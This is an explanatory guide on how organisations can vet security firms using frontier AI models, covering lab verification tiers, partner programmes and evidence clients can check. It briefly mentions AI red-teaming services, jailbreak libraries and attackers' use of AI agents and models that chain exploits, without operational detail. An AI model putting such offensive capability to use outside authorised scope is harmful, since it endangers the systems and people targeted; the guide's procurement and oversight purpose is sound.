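# Vetting security firms that use frontier AI models: what clients can ask and what they can check

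## Who trusts whom when a security firm uses a frontier model?

Organisations have long paid outside firms to watch their computer systems for intruders and to attack those systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. In 2026 many of these firms began using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time, for this work. The developers of these models limit some of the abilities needed for security work to users they have approved. An organisation that hires a security firm therefore relies on an approval that it did not grant and usually cannot see, and on the firm's own account of how it uses the model and where the data goes.

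### The parties and the chain between them

Up to five parties are involved. The lab, such as Anthropic (Claude) or OpenAI (GPT), develops the model and sets the rules for its use. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, may act as an intermediary, running the model and billing for its use. The provider is the security firm or consultancy. It may give part of the job to a subcontractor, such as a freelance tester or a software company whose product has the model built in. The client is the organisation whose systems, data or AI deployments the provider will work on.

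A provider needs the lab's permission to use the model and the client's permission to test the target. The client's permission defines the authorised scope, meaning the systems, methods and dates for which the client has agreed to testing in writing. Neither permission can replace the other. For example, a provider that a lab has approved to use a restricted model still needs a hospital's permission to try to break into its patient portal, and the hospital's permission does not entitle the provider to use the model.

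By default, approval under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers only security work on the approved organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for customers, or external use, needs a separate application. An organisation that relies on outside testers cannot share its approval with them, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. Approval also does not carry over between two accounts of the same company, so a client has no reason to assume that a subcontractor working from its own account is covered by the provider's approval.

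A security firm can lose access to a model through no fault of its own, because a government can restrict whom the lab supplies. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic needed the US government's permission to restore selected organisations' access to Mythos, its strongest line of models for security work.

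Data flows the other way. The client sends the provider its source code, network details and possibly its records, and the provider's staff put some of these into prompts. The prompts go to the model, through a cloud platform if there is one. Anthropic requires most users in its programme to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. The findings then go back to the client. Each party that handles the data may hold a copy, though the client usually has a contract only with the provider.

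The lab and the client don't need to communicate directly. The lab relies on what the security firm says about its own work, and the client relies on what the firm says about its standing with the lab.

### Two kinds of work

Providers sell two things as AI security. The first is security work in which the provider's staff use an AI model to search a client's code for flaws, test whether an intruder could get in, or sort through security alerts. The second is an assessment of the client's own AI system. A hospital might want to know, for example, whether a stranger could get its appointment chatbot to reveal a patient's details. NIST, the US standards institute, made the same distinction in the draft Cyber AI Profile it released in December 2025, which lists securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence as separate focus areas.

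A firm skilled at conventional penetration testing (simulated break-ins) is not necessarily skilled at testing AI systems. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists penetration testing as only one of three strategies for testing an AI system. The second is to check whether the model still behaves as specified, which can reveal tampering with the model or its training data. The third is to attack the model itself and see whether it withstands the attack.

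OWASP also publishes a guide for clients buying this kind of testing, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. Red teaming means attacking a system as a real adversary would. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, published by Help Net Security, summarises the guide's warning signs, two of which are easy to look for. One is a firm that presents a stock library of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) as its own work. The other is a firm that examines only the model's text output and never what the system does with the tools connected to it.

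A lab's approval to use a restricted model is relevant to the first kind of work, but a client can learn almost nothing from it about whether the firm can test a chatbot.

### Dual-use work, and why labs restrict it

When a tester reports a flaw in a server, the client's engineers may object that nobody could exploit it in practice. The tester usually responds by writing an exploit, a program that makes use of the flaw, and showing that it works. An attacker needs the same program, so writing one is dual-use work, meaning that it serves attackers as well as defenders.

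Anthropic separates high-risk but legitimate security work from work with little or no defensive purpose. Cycode, a security vendor that announced it had joined Anthropic's verification programme, says Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft for everybody, and treats exploiting vulnerabilities as high-risk but legitimate. Verified users can have the blocks on high-risk but legitimate work relaxed.

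The labs are cautious because of what the models can now do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. Attackers had already used weaker models. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*).

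A request for an exploit reads much the same whoever types it, so a content filter strict enough to stop criminals will also stop security testers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-release model with cyber restrictions, it told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might get routed away from the model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI's answer was to base access on who is using the tool. Both labs now vet people and organisations as well as filtering prompts.

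This also makes approval commercially valuable, which gives firms a reason to advertise it. By June, according to Axios, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

### How access widened in 2026

OpenAI took the first step on 5 February, when it announced a pilot of vetted access for defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A week later OpenAI widened its programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams.

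Glasswing partners initially asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets, and Anthropic wrote it into their agreements. Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that Anthropic told partners in May they were generally free to disclose their involvement and share findings. Since then, a firm that hints at Glasswing membership has had less reason to say it cannot confirm it.

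Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, with healthcare among the newly represented sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Up to that point, most access had gone to organisations securing their own software or open-source code that others depend on. Over the summer, firms that work for customers gained access too. OpenAI's partner programme let security companies use its models in what they sell without giving their customers direct access to the models (ITPro, *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*). By 10 August, the partners included Accenture, EY, KPMG, PwC and the testing firm NCC Group (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

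Eleven days later, Anthropic said it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products and services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this by arguing that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less to misuse.

The same logic applies to managed services, in which the provider's staff operate the model and the client gets the result. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes the staff as "hands-on-keyboard". Under Anthropic's stricter definition, the client receives only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. This is a sensible way to keep exploits from people who would misuse them, but it also prevents the client from watching the model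 being used, even though the client is paying for the work and its systems are at stake.

The access rules have kept changing. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three access tiers on 6 October, and on 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector teams through Amazon's US government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). A provider's claim about access therefore needs a date. It also shouldn't imply that having the model is enough to make a network safer. When launching its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

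### Five kinds of evidence

A client that cannot watch the work has to judge what the provider shows it. CESG's *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles*, guidance for buyers of cloud services from what was then the British government's information-security authority, dates from 2014, but its distinctions still work. CESG separated a supplier's own assertion from a contractual commitment, from validation by an outsider and from independent testing. With public registers added, and the whole adapted to security firms, the order from weakest to strongest is roughly this:

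1. The provider's statement, on its website or in a sales meeting. The client depends entirely on the provider's honesty, and on its accuracy and completeness too.

2. A contractual promise. Signing a claim does not make it true, but a false one can now cost the provider something. CESG advised specific and measurable terms, because generic clauses may prove unenforceable. "We use AI responsibly" is of little use in a contract. A promise that only named employees will use the model on the client's data gives the client something to hold the firm to.

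3. An attestation report or a certificate. The first is an independent auditor's opinion on an organisation's controls, such as a SOC 2 report. The second is an outside body's confirmation that an organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security. Somebody other than the provider has looked. But CESG warned that a supplier can win a certificate whose scope misses the point, and that the auditor may have had to verify only that a control or a policy exists, which is different from finding that it works.

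4. An entry in a register that someone else keeps, such as a certifier's directory or a list of accredited testing firms. The client looks it up itself, so an altered PDF does not get through. Anthropic applies the same standard to its own applicants: it asks for links to public registries, certification directories or issuers' pages, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot as enough.

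5. A log or test that the client can inspect itself. The hospital's own network records, for instance, show which machines connected to its systems during the agreed test dates. Even this kind of evidence ages, and CESG recommended regular retesting as a service changes.

The order reflects how little the client has to take on the provider's word, not how much the evidence covers. A register entry may be beyond dispute but show only that a name is on a list, while a long audit report, one step lower, may answer a dozen questions about how the firm handles data.

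Outside scrutiny also varies widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so they may catch glaring gaps between policy and documents but not intentional concealment. At the second, they rely mainly on direct evidence gathered over months, but they are still more likely to find honest mistakes than fraud. The paper is about companies like Anthropic, but the same caution applies to a small testing firm, whose claim to be "independently audited" means little until the client knows what the auditor saw.

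A lab's approval also has this weakness. To reach the tier meant for penetration testers, a firm must attest to Anthropic that it has certain controls, including background checks and organisation-controlled devices. "Verified" status therefore depends partly on what the firm has told the lab about itself.

Managed services also limit the fifth kind of evidence. If the client may not see raw output, it probably cannot get a complete transcript of the model's work. But it can reasonably ask for a record of which staff accounts used the model, when, and against which systems, because that record need not contain any output.

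### The hospital and the 40-person firm

Suppose a hospital network wants an outside firm to test its patient portal and the systems behind it, and may later want its appointment chatbot tested too. It is considering a firm with 40 employees that claims on its website to be an AI lab's partner, to be verified for cyber work, to hold SOC 2 and ISO certificates, and to monitor all model use.

The following sections test each claim. For now, all four are only the provider's statements, including the one about certificates, since a logo on a web page doesn't prove that the firm holds a certificate. All four could also be true but misleading. The partnership might be an agreement to resell the lab's products. The verification might cover only the firm's own network. The certificates might belong to a parent company or exclude the team that does the testing. The hospital would also want to know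 whether the monitoring of "all" model use includes a freelancer who works from home on a laptop when the firm is busy.

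## Is the firm allowed to use a restricted model for its clients?

OpenAI and Anthropic first approve a firm for work on its own systems, and ask for more before it may use the same access for paying clients. If the 40-person firm has only the first approval, its claim to be "verified for cyber work" may be true, but it would break the lab's rules by using the model on the hospital's patient portal.

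### Anthropic's three tiers

Anyone can buy most of Anthropic's models, but according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on these models "block most cyber work". The verification programme, which relaxes them, had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three, so a client can no longer tell from the word "verified" what a firm may do. Anthropic sets these conditions:

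| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
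| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Controls the applicant must attest | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; keys replaced at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; controls on outbound network traffic; background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

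An access key is a long password that a program uses to reach the model. A phishing-resistant login is one that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a login that requires a physical security key.

The hospital wants testers to break in, so it needs a firm with Red Team Access. Defense Access would be enough for a firm that watches the hospital's network, investigates an incident or confirms flaws that somebody else has reported. The hospital has no reason to insist on Specialized Access. Anthropic reserves that tier for attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks, and reviews every application for it with the US government. Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation.

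A firm that applied for Red Team Access may have only Defense Access so far. Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application, and Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. In the meantime, the firm can truthfully call itself a member of the programme, but it may not use the relaxed safeguards to write an exploit for the hospital's portal.

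Individuals can also get Defense Access, but their approval covers only them. If one of the firm's testers was verified through a personal subscription, that approval doesn't cover the other 39 people.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding. If the hospital wants to test how its portal handles such an attack, the firm will have to do so without Claude.

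From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived access keys. A firm that joined in October on the old terms may have to change its setup, and a client can ask whether it has.

### What a testing firm has to prove

Besides attesting to these controls, a security or penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must give Anthropic one of four proofs, in the firm's own name:

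- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, meaning an organisation that may assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws;
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that deal with cyberattacks;
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw;
- a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK (a British government scheme) or FedRAMP 3PAO (for assessors in the US government's cloud security programme).

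A firm needs only one of these proofs, and they take very different amounts of effort. A firm can earn a CVE credit if one employee finds one flaw, whereas an accreditation requires an outside body to examine the firm itself. A client that knows only that the firm met Anthropic's conditions can ask which proof it used and then look it up.

A smaller firm without any of the four can still qualify by meeting every condition on a longer list. Its business registration must be at least a year old, and it must publish information about its testing services. It needs at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted statement of work, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. The hospital's 40-person firm may well have qualified this way. If so, it already has a redacted document or a reference that it can show the hospital.

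Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its list of evidence for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, although Red Team Access covers only authorised testing. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that Anthropic has checked how the firm gets permission from its clients. The hospital has to settle the firm's permission in the authorised scope.

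### Selling the work to customers

A firm with the right tier still needs approval to use the model for clients. The tier itself covers internal use, which Anthropic says includes any bug hunting the firm does independently under a software maker's reward programme. For external use, the firm must register each service or product it wants to sell and get each one approved. A firm with approval for a code-review service, for example, needs another approval before it may sell penetration tests.

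Anthropic sorts these offerings by how much control the customer has over the model:

- A managed service gives the customer no control. Anthropic is accepting applications, and the firm has to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive.
- In a constrained product, customers use something the firm has built for defensive work, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is accepting applications only at the level of Defense Access, and only with data retention switched on.
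- An unconstrained product is anything else that customers use, such as a tool that lets them write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet take applications for these.

The hospital's portal test would have to be a managed service. An automated tool that the hospital ran itself to attack the portal would not qualify as a constrained product, because those products are limited to defensive work. The firm also could not give the hospital's staff a chat window for asking Mythos about their network with the safeguards relaxed. If a salesperson demonstrates such a window, the hospital has good reason to doubt that Anthropic has approved it.

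A firm that serves customers without explicit approval violates the programme's terms and can be removed from the programme. The hospital can still consider a firm that doesn't have approval yet. Anthropic aims to decide on a managed service or constrained product in about a week, so a firm that already has Red Team Access could apply after its first meeting with the hospital and might have an answer before testing starts. The hospital can make the start date depend on approval.

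Some firms will answer that they get Claude through a cloud company and have no account with Anthropic. They still need Anthropic's approval. Firms that use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Web Services create an Anthropic account, link their cloud account to it and apply in Anthropic's portal. Anthropic's approval does not cover models that Google or Microsoft develop themselves. If the firm uses one of those models, the client should ask the firm for the terms on which the developer supplies it.

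### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme has a similar structure. In August, *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI had given Daybreak, its suite of security products, two new access tiers for approved defenders. Under Daybreak Blue, some of OpenAI's general-purpose models refuse less often when an approved user asks for defensive help, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for security and covers penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply for Red.

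Approval for a tier does not cover every model. All organisations with Red may use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need further approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI relaxes the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, only under Red, so they still apply under Blue. A firm that advertises "OpenAI's most advanced cyber model" should be able to name the model and show an approval that covers it.

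OpenAI describes its vetting in more general terms than Anthropic does. It may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it expects to use. It may also have a company called Persona verify the business before making its own checks. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which lets them control every employee's login from one place. OpenAI says no contract or purchase guarantees access, so a firm that spends heavily on OpenAI's products may still not have Daybreak approval.

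*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide for administrators, limits access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A penetration test that a hospital pays for is such a service, so the hospital's signed permission is not enough. A provider could believe in good faith that it is, because OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, and lists penetration testing among the uses of Red. The allowance for other people's systems still covers, for example, a company testing software that it runs on a hosting firm's machines, if the hosting firm agrees.

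OpenAI does not allow approved users to use Daybreak for customers, and refers those who want to do so to the partner programme.

### OpenAI's partner route

In August, OpenAI invited firms to apply to that programme under the name Daybreak Cyber partner program, but it now calls it the Daybreak Defense Network. A provider that uses the older name may just have an old website.

A firm first submits an expression of interest. If its plans fit, OpenAI contacts it, helps it build and validate a product or service, and supports the launch. OpenAI warns that submitting interest does not guarantee a place in the programme or access to a model. A firm can therefore be "working with OpenAI on Daybreak" for some time before it has anything it may use on a client's systems.

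Once approved, partners use the same two tiers as everyone else. Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, a reprint of OpenAI's August announcement, describes partners using Blue or Red depending on the work, including penetration tests for customers. The customers get no access to the models. The partner agrees the boundaries of each engagement with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. According to the announcement, the safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. This doesn't guarantee any of them for a particular job, so the client has to ask which ones will apply.

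SecurityBrief Asia reports OpenAI's figure of 2,000 organisations and workspaces approved for Daybreak, including cyber security firms. OpenAI has named far fewer partners. Its August announcement listed 16, and others have joined since. Many of the security firms with access may therefore have it only for their own systems.

A firm can also become a member before it starts using the models for clients. On 8 October 2026 TrustedSec, an American testing company, announced that it had joined the Daybreak Defense Network. It said that it "plans to" bring OpenAI's models into its consulting work through Blue and Red, "where approved", and that it would evaluate individual workflows before using them more widely. The wording is careful, but a client that read only the headline could easily have concluded that TrustedSec's testers were already using Red on customers' networks, which the announcement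 does not support. The client would need to ask whether the service has launched, and with which tier and model.

### What a Daybreak user agrees to

In August, organisations that applied to OpenAI's programme had to accept a participant addendum, which became part of their main contract. Under it, OpenAI grants access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and an organisation may use that access only to enable "its own personnel" to do the work. The approval applies to specific credentials, which are the organisation's ID, its access keys and the IDs of individual users. The organisation may not give these credentials to anyone outside. It also may not share or sell access to the model's abilities without OpenAI's express written consent in advance.

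A provider that builds Daybreak into a paid service should therefore be able to point to that consent, or to a partner agreement that gives the same permission. The provider also had to describe its intended use correctly on the application form, and it must tell OpenAI about any material change. If it applied as a company protecting its own network and later began testing hospitals' security, it should have told OpenAI. False or outdated answers put it in material breach of the contract.

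It is unclear whether the August wording still binds new applicants. The application form is now *Request Daybreak Access*, and enterprises normally apply inside OpenAI's products and complete the form only if OpenAI tells them to. OpenAI's general *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, contain no clause on Daybreak.

The main restrictions also appear outside the addendum, though. OpenAI's current guidance still rules out resale and any access for third-party customers. Its ordinary contract, in the copy that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April, forbids customers to share login credentials between users or to resell or lease access to an account (OpenAI, 2026). If the exact wording matters, for example in deciding whether a subcontractor counts as personnel, the client should ask for the terms this provider accepted and the date it accepted them.

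### Why a client may not lend its own access

Even if the hospital had its own approval, neither lab would permit it to give the outside testers a login for two weeks instead of waiting for their firm to get approved.

An organisation with Red Team Access may add only members of the team named in its application to Anthropic, and each member must meet the tier's security requirements. A visiting tester with another company's laptop doesn't meet these conditions. The tester's own firm can vouch for its staff and machines, but the hospital can't.

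OpenAI's addendum has the same effect, and it also makes an organisation responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If someone borrowed the hospital's login and attacked the wrong company with it, OpenAI would hold the hospital responsible. The addendum leaves open whether a freelancer on a six-month contract counts as the hospital's own personnel. A client with such a freelancer should get OpenAI's answer in writing before creating the account.

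If the hospital has its own approval for Defense Access, its security staff could still use Claude to sort through the testers' findings, confirm the serious ones and check the fixes. This would count as internal use because the hospital's own staff would be working on its own systems. The outside firm would still carry out the break-in.

### When a firm needs no special access

Plenty of security work doesn't require a restricted model. Anthropic says customers can use its generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. OpenAI says the same of secure code review, patching and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system).

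A firm can do this kind of work for clients too. Anthropic advises firms whose approval covers only internal use to keep customer traffic in a separate workspace, a part of the firm's account where the normal safeguards apply. A firm could therefore use Mythos with relaxed safeguards to protect its own network and an ordinary Claude model for its clients without breaking any rule. It would mislead the hospital only if its website implied that clients get the first arrangement. Small firms on Anthropic's Team plan need to take particular care because the relaxed safeguards apply to every user in the organisation. Anthropic tells firms not to serve customers from that plan until the service has its own approval.

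The 40-person firm might have its testers use an ordinary model to help them read the source code, then attack the portal by hand with conventional tools. The firm would need the hospital's permission and would have to follow the lab's normal terms. If the hospital rejected the firm for having no special approval, it could lose good testers for no benefit.

A firm's claim that Claude writes its exploits deserves more doubt if the firm has no approval, because Anthropic's ordinary models block most work of that kind. Either Claude does less than the firm claims or the firm uses a different model, and the hospital can ask which is true.

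Some firms use a security product with a model already built in. If the product returns results without letting the firm direct the model, the product's maker needs the approval, not the firm. The hospital should ask for the product's name and whether the firm's licence allows it to use the product on customers' systems. Some third-party platforms that run on Claude offer the relaxed safeguards, but to use them the firm itself must enrol with Anthropic through a link that the platform supplies.

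### What the client can ask to see

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions, in its guidance on these programmes, a list where clients can look up a firm, and neither describes another way for them to confirm its status. OpenAI does publish the names of some partners, which helps if the firm is among them, but a missing name is only weak evidence that the firm isn't a partner. For example, the use cases on OpenAI's partner page come from 16 companies, and NCC Group, which OpenAI named as a partner in August, is not one of them. A client can also ask OpenAI's sales team, which handles enquiries about Daybreak, but OpenAI doesn't promise an answer about a particular firm.

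Most of the proof therefore has to come from the provider. For Claude, the hospital can ask for these things:

- The decision on the firm's tier. Anthropic sends decisions by email and shows the current status in its verification portal.
- The approval for the service the hospital is buying, under the name that appears in the contract. Firms register their offerings in a separate part of the portal, so a document about the tier alone is not enough.
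- The application and the programme's terms, which the firm can download as a PDF. The firm can black out other clients' names.
- The account that holds the approval. The hospital can write its identifier into the contract and require the testers to work only from that account.

The application is useful because it records how the firm described its work to Anthropic. For Red Team Access, the hospital can also check that the testers it will meet belong to the team named in the application. But Anthropic may have granted less than the firm asked for, and a PDF is easy to alter. The hospital can get better evidence by watching on a shared screen while someone from the firm signs in to the portal and opens the status page. This is weaker evidence than a public register because the firm still controls what appears on the screen, but a live session is harder to fake than a document.

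A firm that uses Daybreak has different records. When OpenAI approves an organisation, it confirms which models and users the approval covers and which workspace or project they should use. An employee who uses the models through ChatGPT can show the "Daybreak Access" entry in the general settings. For projects on its developer platform, OpenAI displays the control for Red only to eligible organisations. The firm could show any of this in a few minutes without revealing a client's secrets.

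However, it would prove only that the firm has Blue or Red. Because partners use the same tiers, the hospital cannot tell from these settings whether OpenAI has allowed the firm to serve customers. The hospital also needs to see the partner agreement or another written consent that covers the service.

A client learns little about a firm's approval by asking the model a question during a sales meeting. According to OpenAI, an ordinary reply doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. A refusal doesn't show that the firm lacks approval either, since some safeguards remain after approval and a wrong setting can also cause a refusal.

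All of this evidence goes out of date. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and their owners had to reapply. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. If the hospital sees the approval in January, it should ask to see the approval again when the test begins in April.

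Some firms will say that their agreement with the lab is confidential. The hospital can accept a copy with the prices and other clients blacked out, as long as it still shows the name of the service, the tier and the date. If the firm refuses, the hospital can ask for a signed statement that the approval exists and covers the test it is about to buy. Anthropic requires every application for a managed service to include the name and title of a company officer who signs off on it, and the hospital can ask that officer to sign the statement.

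## What does being a lab's partner show about a firm?

The hospital's 40-person firm also says on its website that it is an AI lab's partner. A reader might take this to mean that the lab has examined the firm's security work, but labs use the word "partner" for several relationships, and few of them involve such an examination. With Anthropic alone, the firm could mean any of these:

- It belongs to the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's commercial programme for firms that help businesses put Claude to use.
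- It took part in Project Glasswing.
- It builds on Claude. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) uses "partners" in this sense for companies such as Wiz and Palo Alto Networks.
- It has accepted the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, a document that Anthropic attaches to applications to serve customers. Firms accept the addendum before Anthropic reviews the application, so a signed copy doesn't prove approval.

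The hospital should therefore ask which programme the firm means. A small consultancy most likely means the Claude Partner Network.

### What the partner agreement gives and withholds

To join the network, a firm applies through Anthropic's partner portal, gets written approval and accepts the *Claude Partner Network Agreement*. Anthropic has sole discretion over whether to admit the firm and at what level. A member may display Anthropic's trademarks while in good standing, and may receive funding and other benefits.

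Membership does not give the firm any right to access, use or resell Claude. The firm needs an ordinary customer contract to use Claude at all, and separate approvals from Anthropic for dual-use work and for client work. If the hospital asks to see those approvals and the firm sends a partner certificate instead, the hospital still doesn't know whether the firm has them.

The agreement defines "Partner of Anthropic" only as membership of the programme. The firm is not Anthropic's agent and may not make promises on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for what members say about the programme, and the agreement gives no rights to outsiders such as the hospital. A salesperson who says Anthropic stands behind the firm's testing is therefore making a promise the firm has agreed not to make.

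Members need Anthropic's written consent to issue a press release about their membership, although they may make statements similar to ones it has already approved. The hospital can ask whether Anthropic approved the firm's wording, but approval would apply to the description of the membership and wouldn't be a judgement of the firm's work.

Anthropic can end a membership immediately if the firm deliberately misrepresents its involvement, including its level. Either side can also end it without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. A former member must take down Anthropic's trademarks and stop calling itself a partner, but old news articles about the partnership will probably stay online.

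The agreement lets Anthropic inspect a member's records to check that the member has followed the agreement and the law. Anthropic does not commit to checking whether the firm's penetration tests find the flaws they should. Members must also report a confirmed security incident within 72 hours if it affects Anthropic's confidential information. The agreement has no such rule for the hospital's data, so the hospital needs its own reporting clause.

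Some of the rules are in a programme guide that Anthropic keeps in the partner portal, and the guide overrides the agreement if the two conflict. If the firm relies on the guide, the hospital should ask to see the relevant passage.

### What the levels measure

New members start at a level called Registered. To move up, a consultancy has to reach the thresholds in Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026):

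| Level | Certified staff | Customers using Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | A commitment to have 10 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, in at least three regions | 15 |

Employees count only if they hold a current certificate and have used Claude in the past 90 days. Global Premier firms also need a joint business plan with Anthropic.

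None of these thresholds concerns security. A firm could reach Select by setting up Claude to search documents for two law firms. Karl Kadon, who runs Anthropic's partner relations, said in CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* that the levels don't necessarily distinguish firms by proficiency. He said some of the measures are a firm's reach and its ability to build relationships and invest alongside Anthropic.

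The thresholds are the same for small firms, so the hospital can quickly check a firm's claimed tier against its headcount. A firm with 40 employees can reach Select, but it can't have the 100 certified people needed for Preferred. If it advertises itself as Preferred, either the claim is wrong or the firm is counting staff from other companies. It might be part of a larger group, since Anthropic can credit certificates earned at several related companies to one partner record.

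A firm's level can also be out of date. Anthropic verifies the numbers every quarter and promotes firms in January and July, with an extra round in October 2026. But it normally demotes them only at the review on 31 December, after 90 days' notice and a chance to recover. If most of a firm's certified staff left in February, the firm would probably keep its level for the rest of the year.

A high level doesn't imply a long record in the programme either. The consultancy Bain joined at the top level in August, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026).

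### What the staff exams test

Anthropic offers four exams, which only employees of partner firms can take. According to Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026), the Associate exam covers everyday use of Claude and suits anyone on a Claude project, including project leads. The Developer exam is for engineers who build applications. The two Architect exams cover the design of whole systems, and the harder one also covers governance and evaluation for large companies.

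Pearson, an exam company, checks each candidate's identity and supervises the exam. Candidates get 120 minutes to answer closed-book multiple-choice questions and need 720 points to pass, on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Fees range from $99 to $175. According to Anthropic, a certificate lasts 12 months, and its holder can then renew it by passing a free, unsupervised assessment.

CloudThat, a training company, lists five subject areas for the easier Architect exam: designing AI agents (27 percent), configuring Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool (20 percent), writing prompts (20 percent), connecting Claude to other tools (18 percent), and managing the information the model works from (15 percent). None of the five is security testing. A pass is decent evidence that a tester can set up Claude competently, but someone who has never broken into a computer system could also pass.

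The published definition of the partner levels counts any current Anthropic certificate, so ten project leads who passed the Associate exam would seem to be enough for the Select level. The certificates are also common. Channel Partners Conference & Expo's *Anthropic Points to Partner Progress for Claude* reports more than 50,000 certified consultants at over 1,700 organisations.

A certificate belongs to the employee, who keeps it after moving to another firm, so the hospital should ask for the certificates of the people who will work on its portal. Holders get a digital badge from a company called Credly and can share it online. The firm may have to collect these badges from its staff, because Anthropic's portal has shown firms only their total number of certificates.

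### OpenAI's two networks

OpenAI (2026) launched its own partner network in June, with levels called Select, Advanced and Elite. It judges firms on sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI and experience of deploying its products. So a high level at OpenAI partly reflects how much a firm has sold, whereas Anthropic says it rewards new business separately from its levels.

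The names of the partner levels are easy to confuse. Both networks have a Select level, and CRN used "Elite" for Anthropic's highest level, which Anthropic calls Global Premier. A firm that advertises itself as an "Elite partner" needs to say which lab it partners with.

OpenAI plans to offer specialisations in the network, including one in cybersecurity. That specialisation could be more useful to the hospital than a level, because it would at least concern the right field. But OpenAI didn't explain in its launch announcement what a firm must do to earn it. Colleen Kapase, who leads the network, said in CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* that earning a specialisation is the first criterion for moving up a level. Since firms can also specialise in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a high level doesn't show that a firm has the cybersecurity specialisation.

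The Daybreak Defense Network is separate from this partner network. By early September its members had announced more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The form on OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* page is for "a future phase" of the programme, so a firm that has only filled it in hasn't joined.

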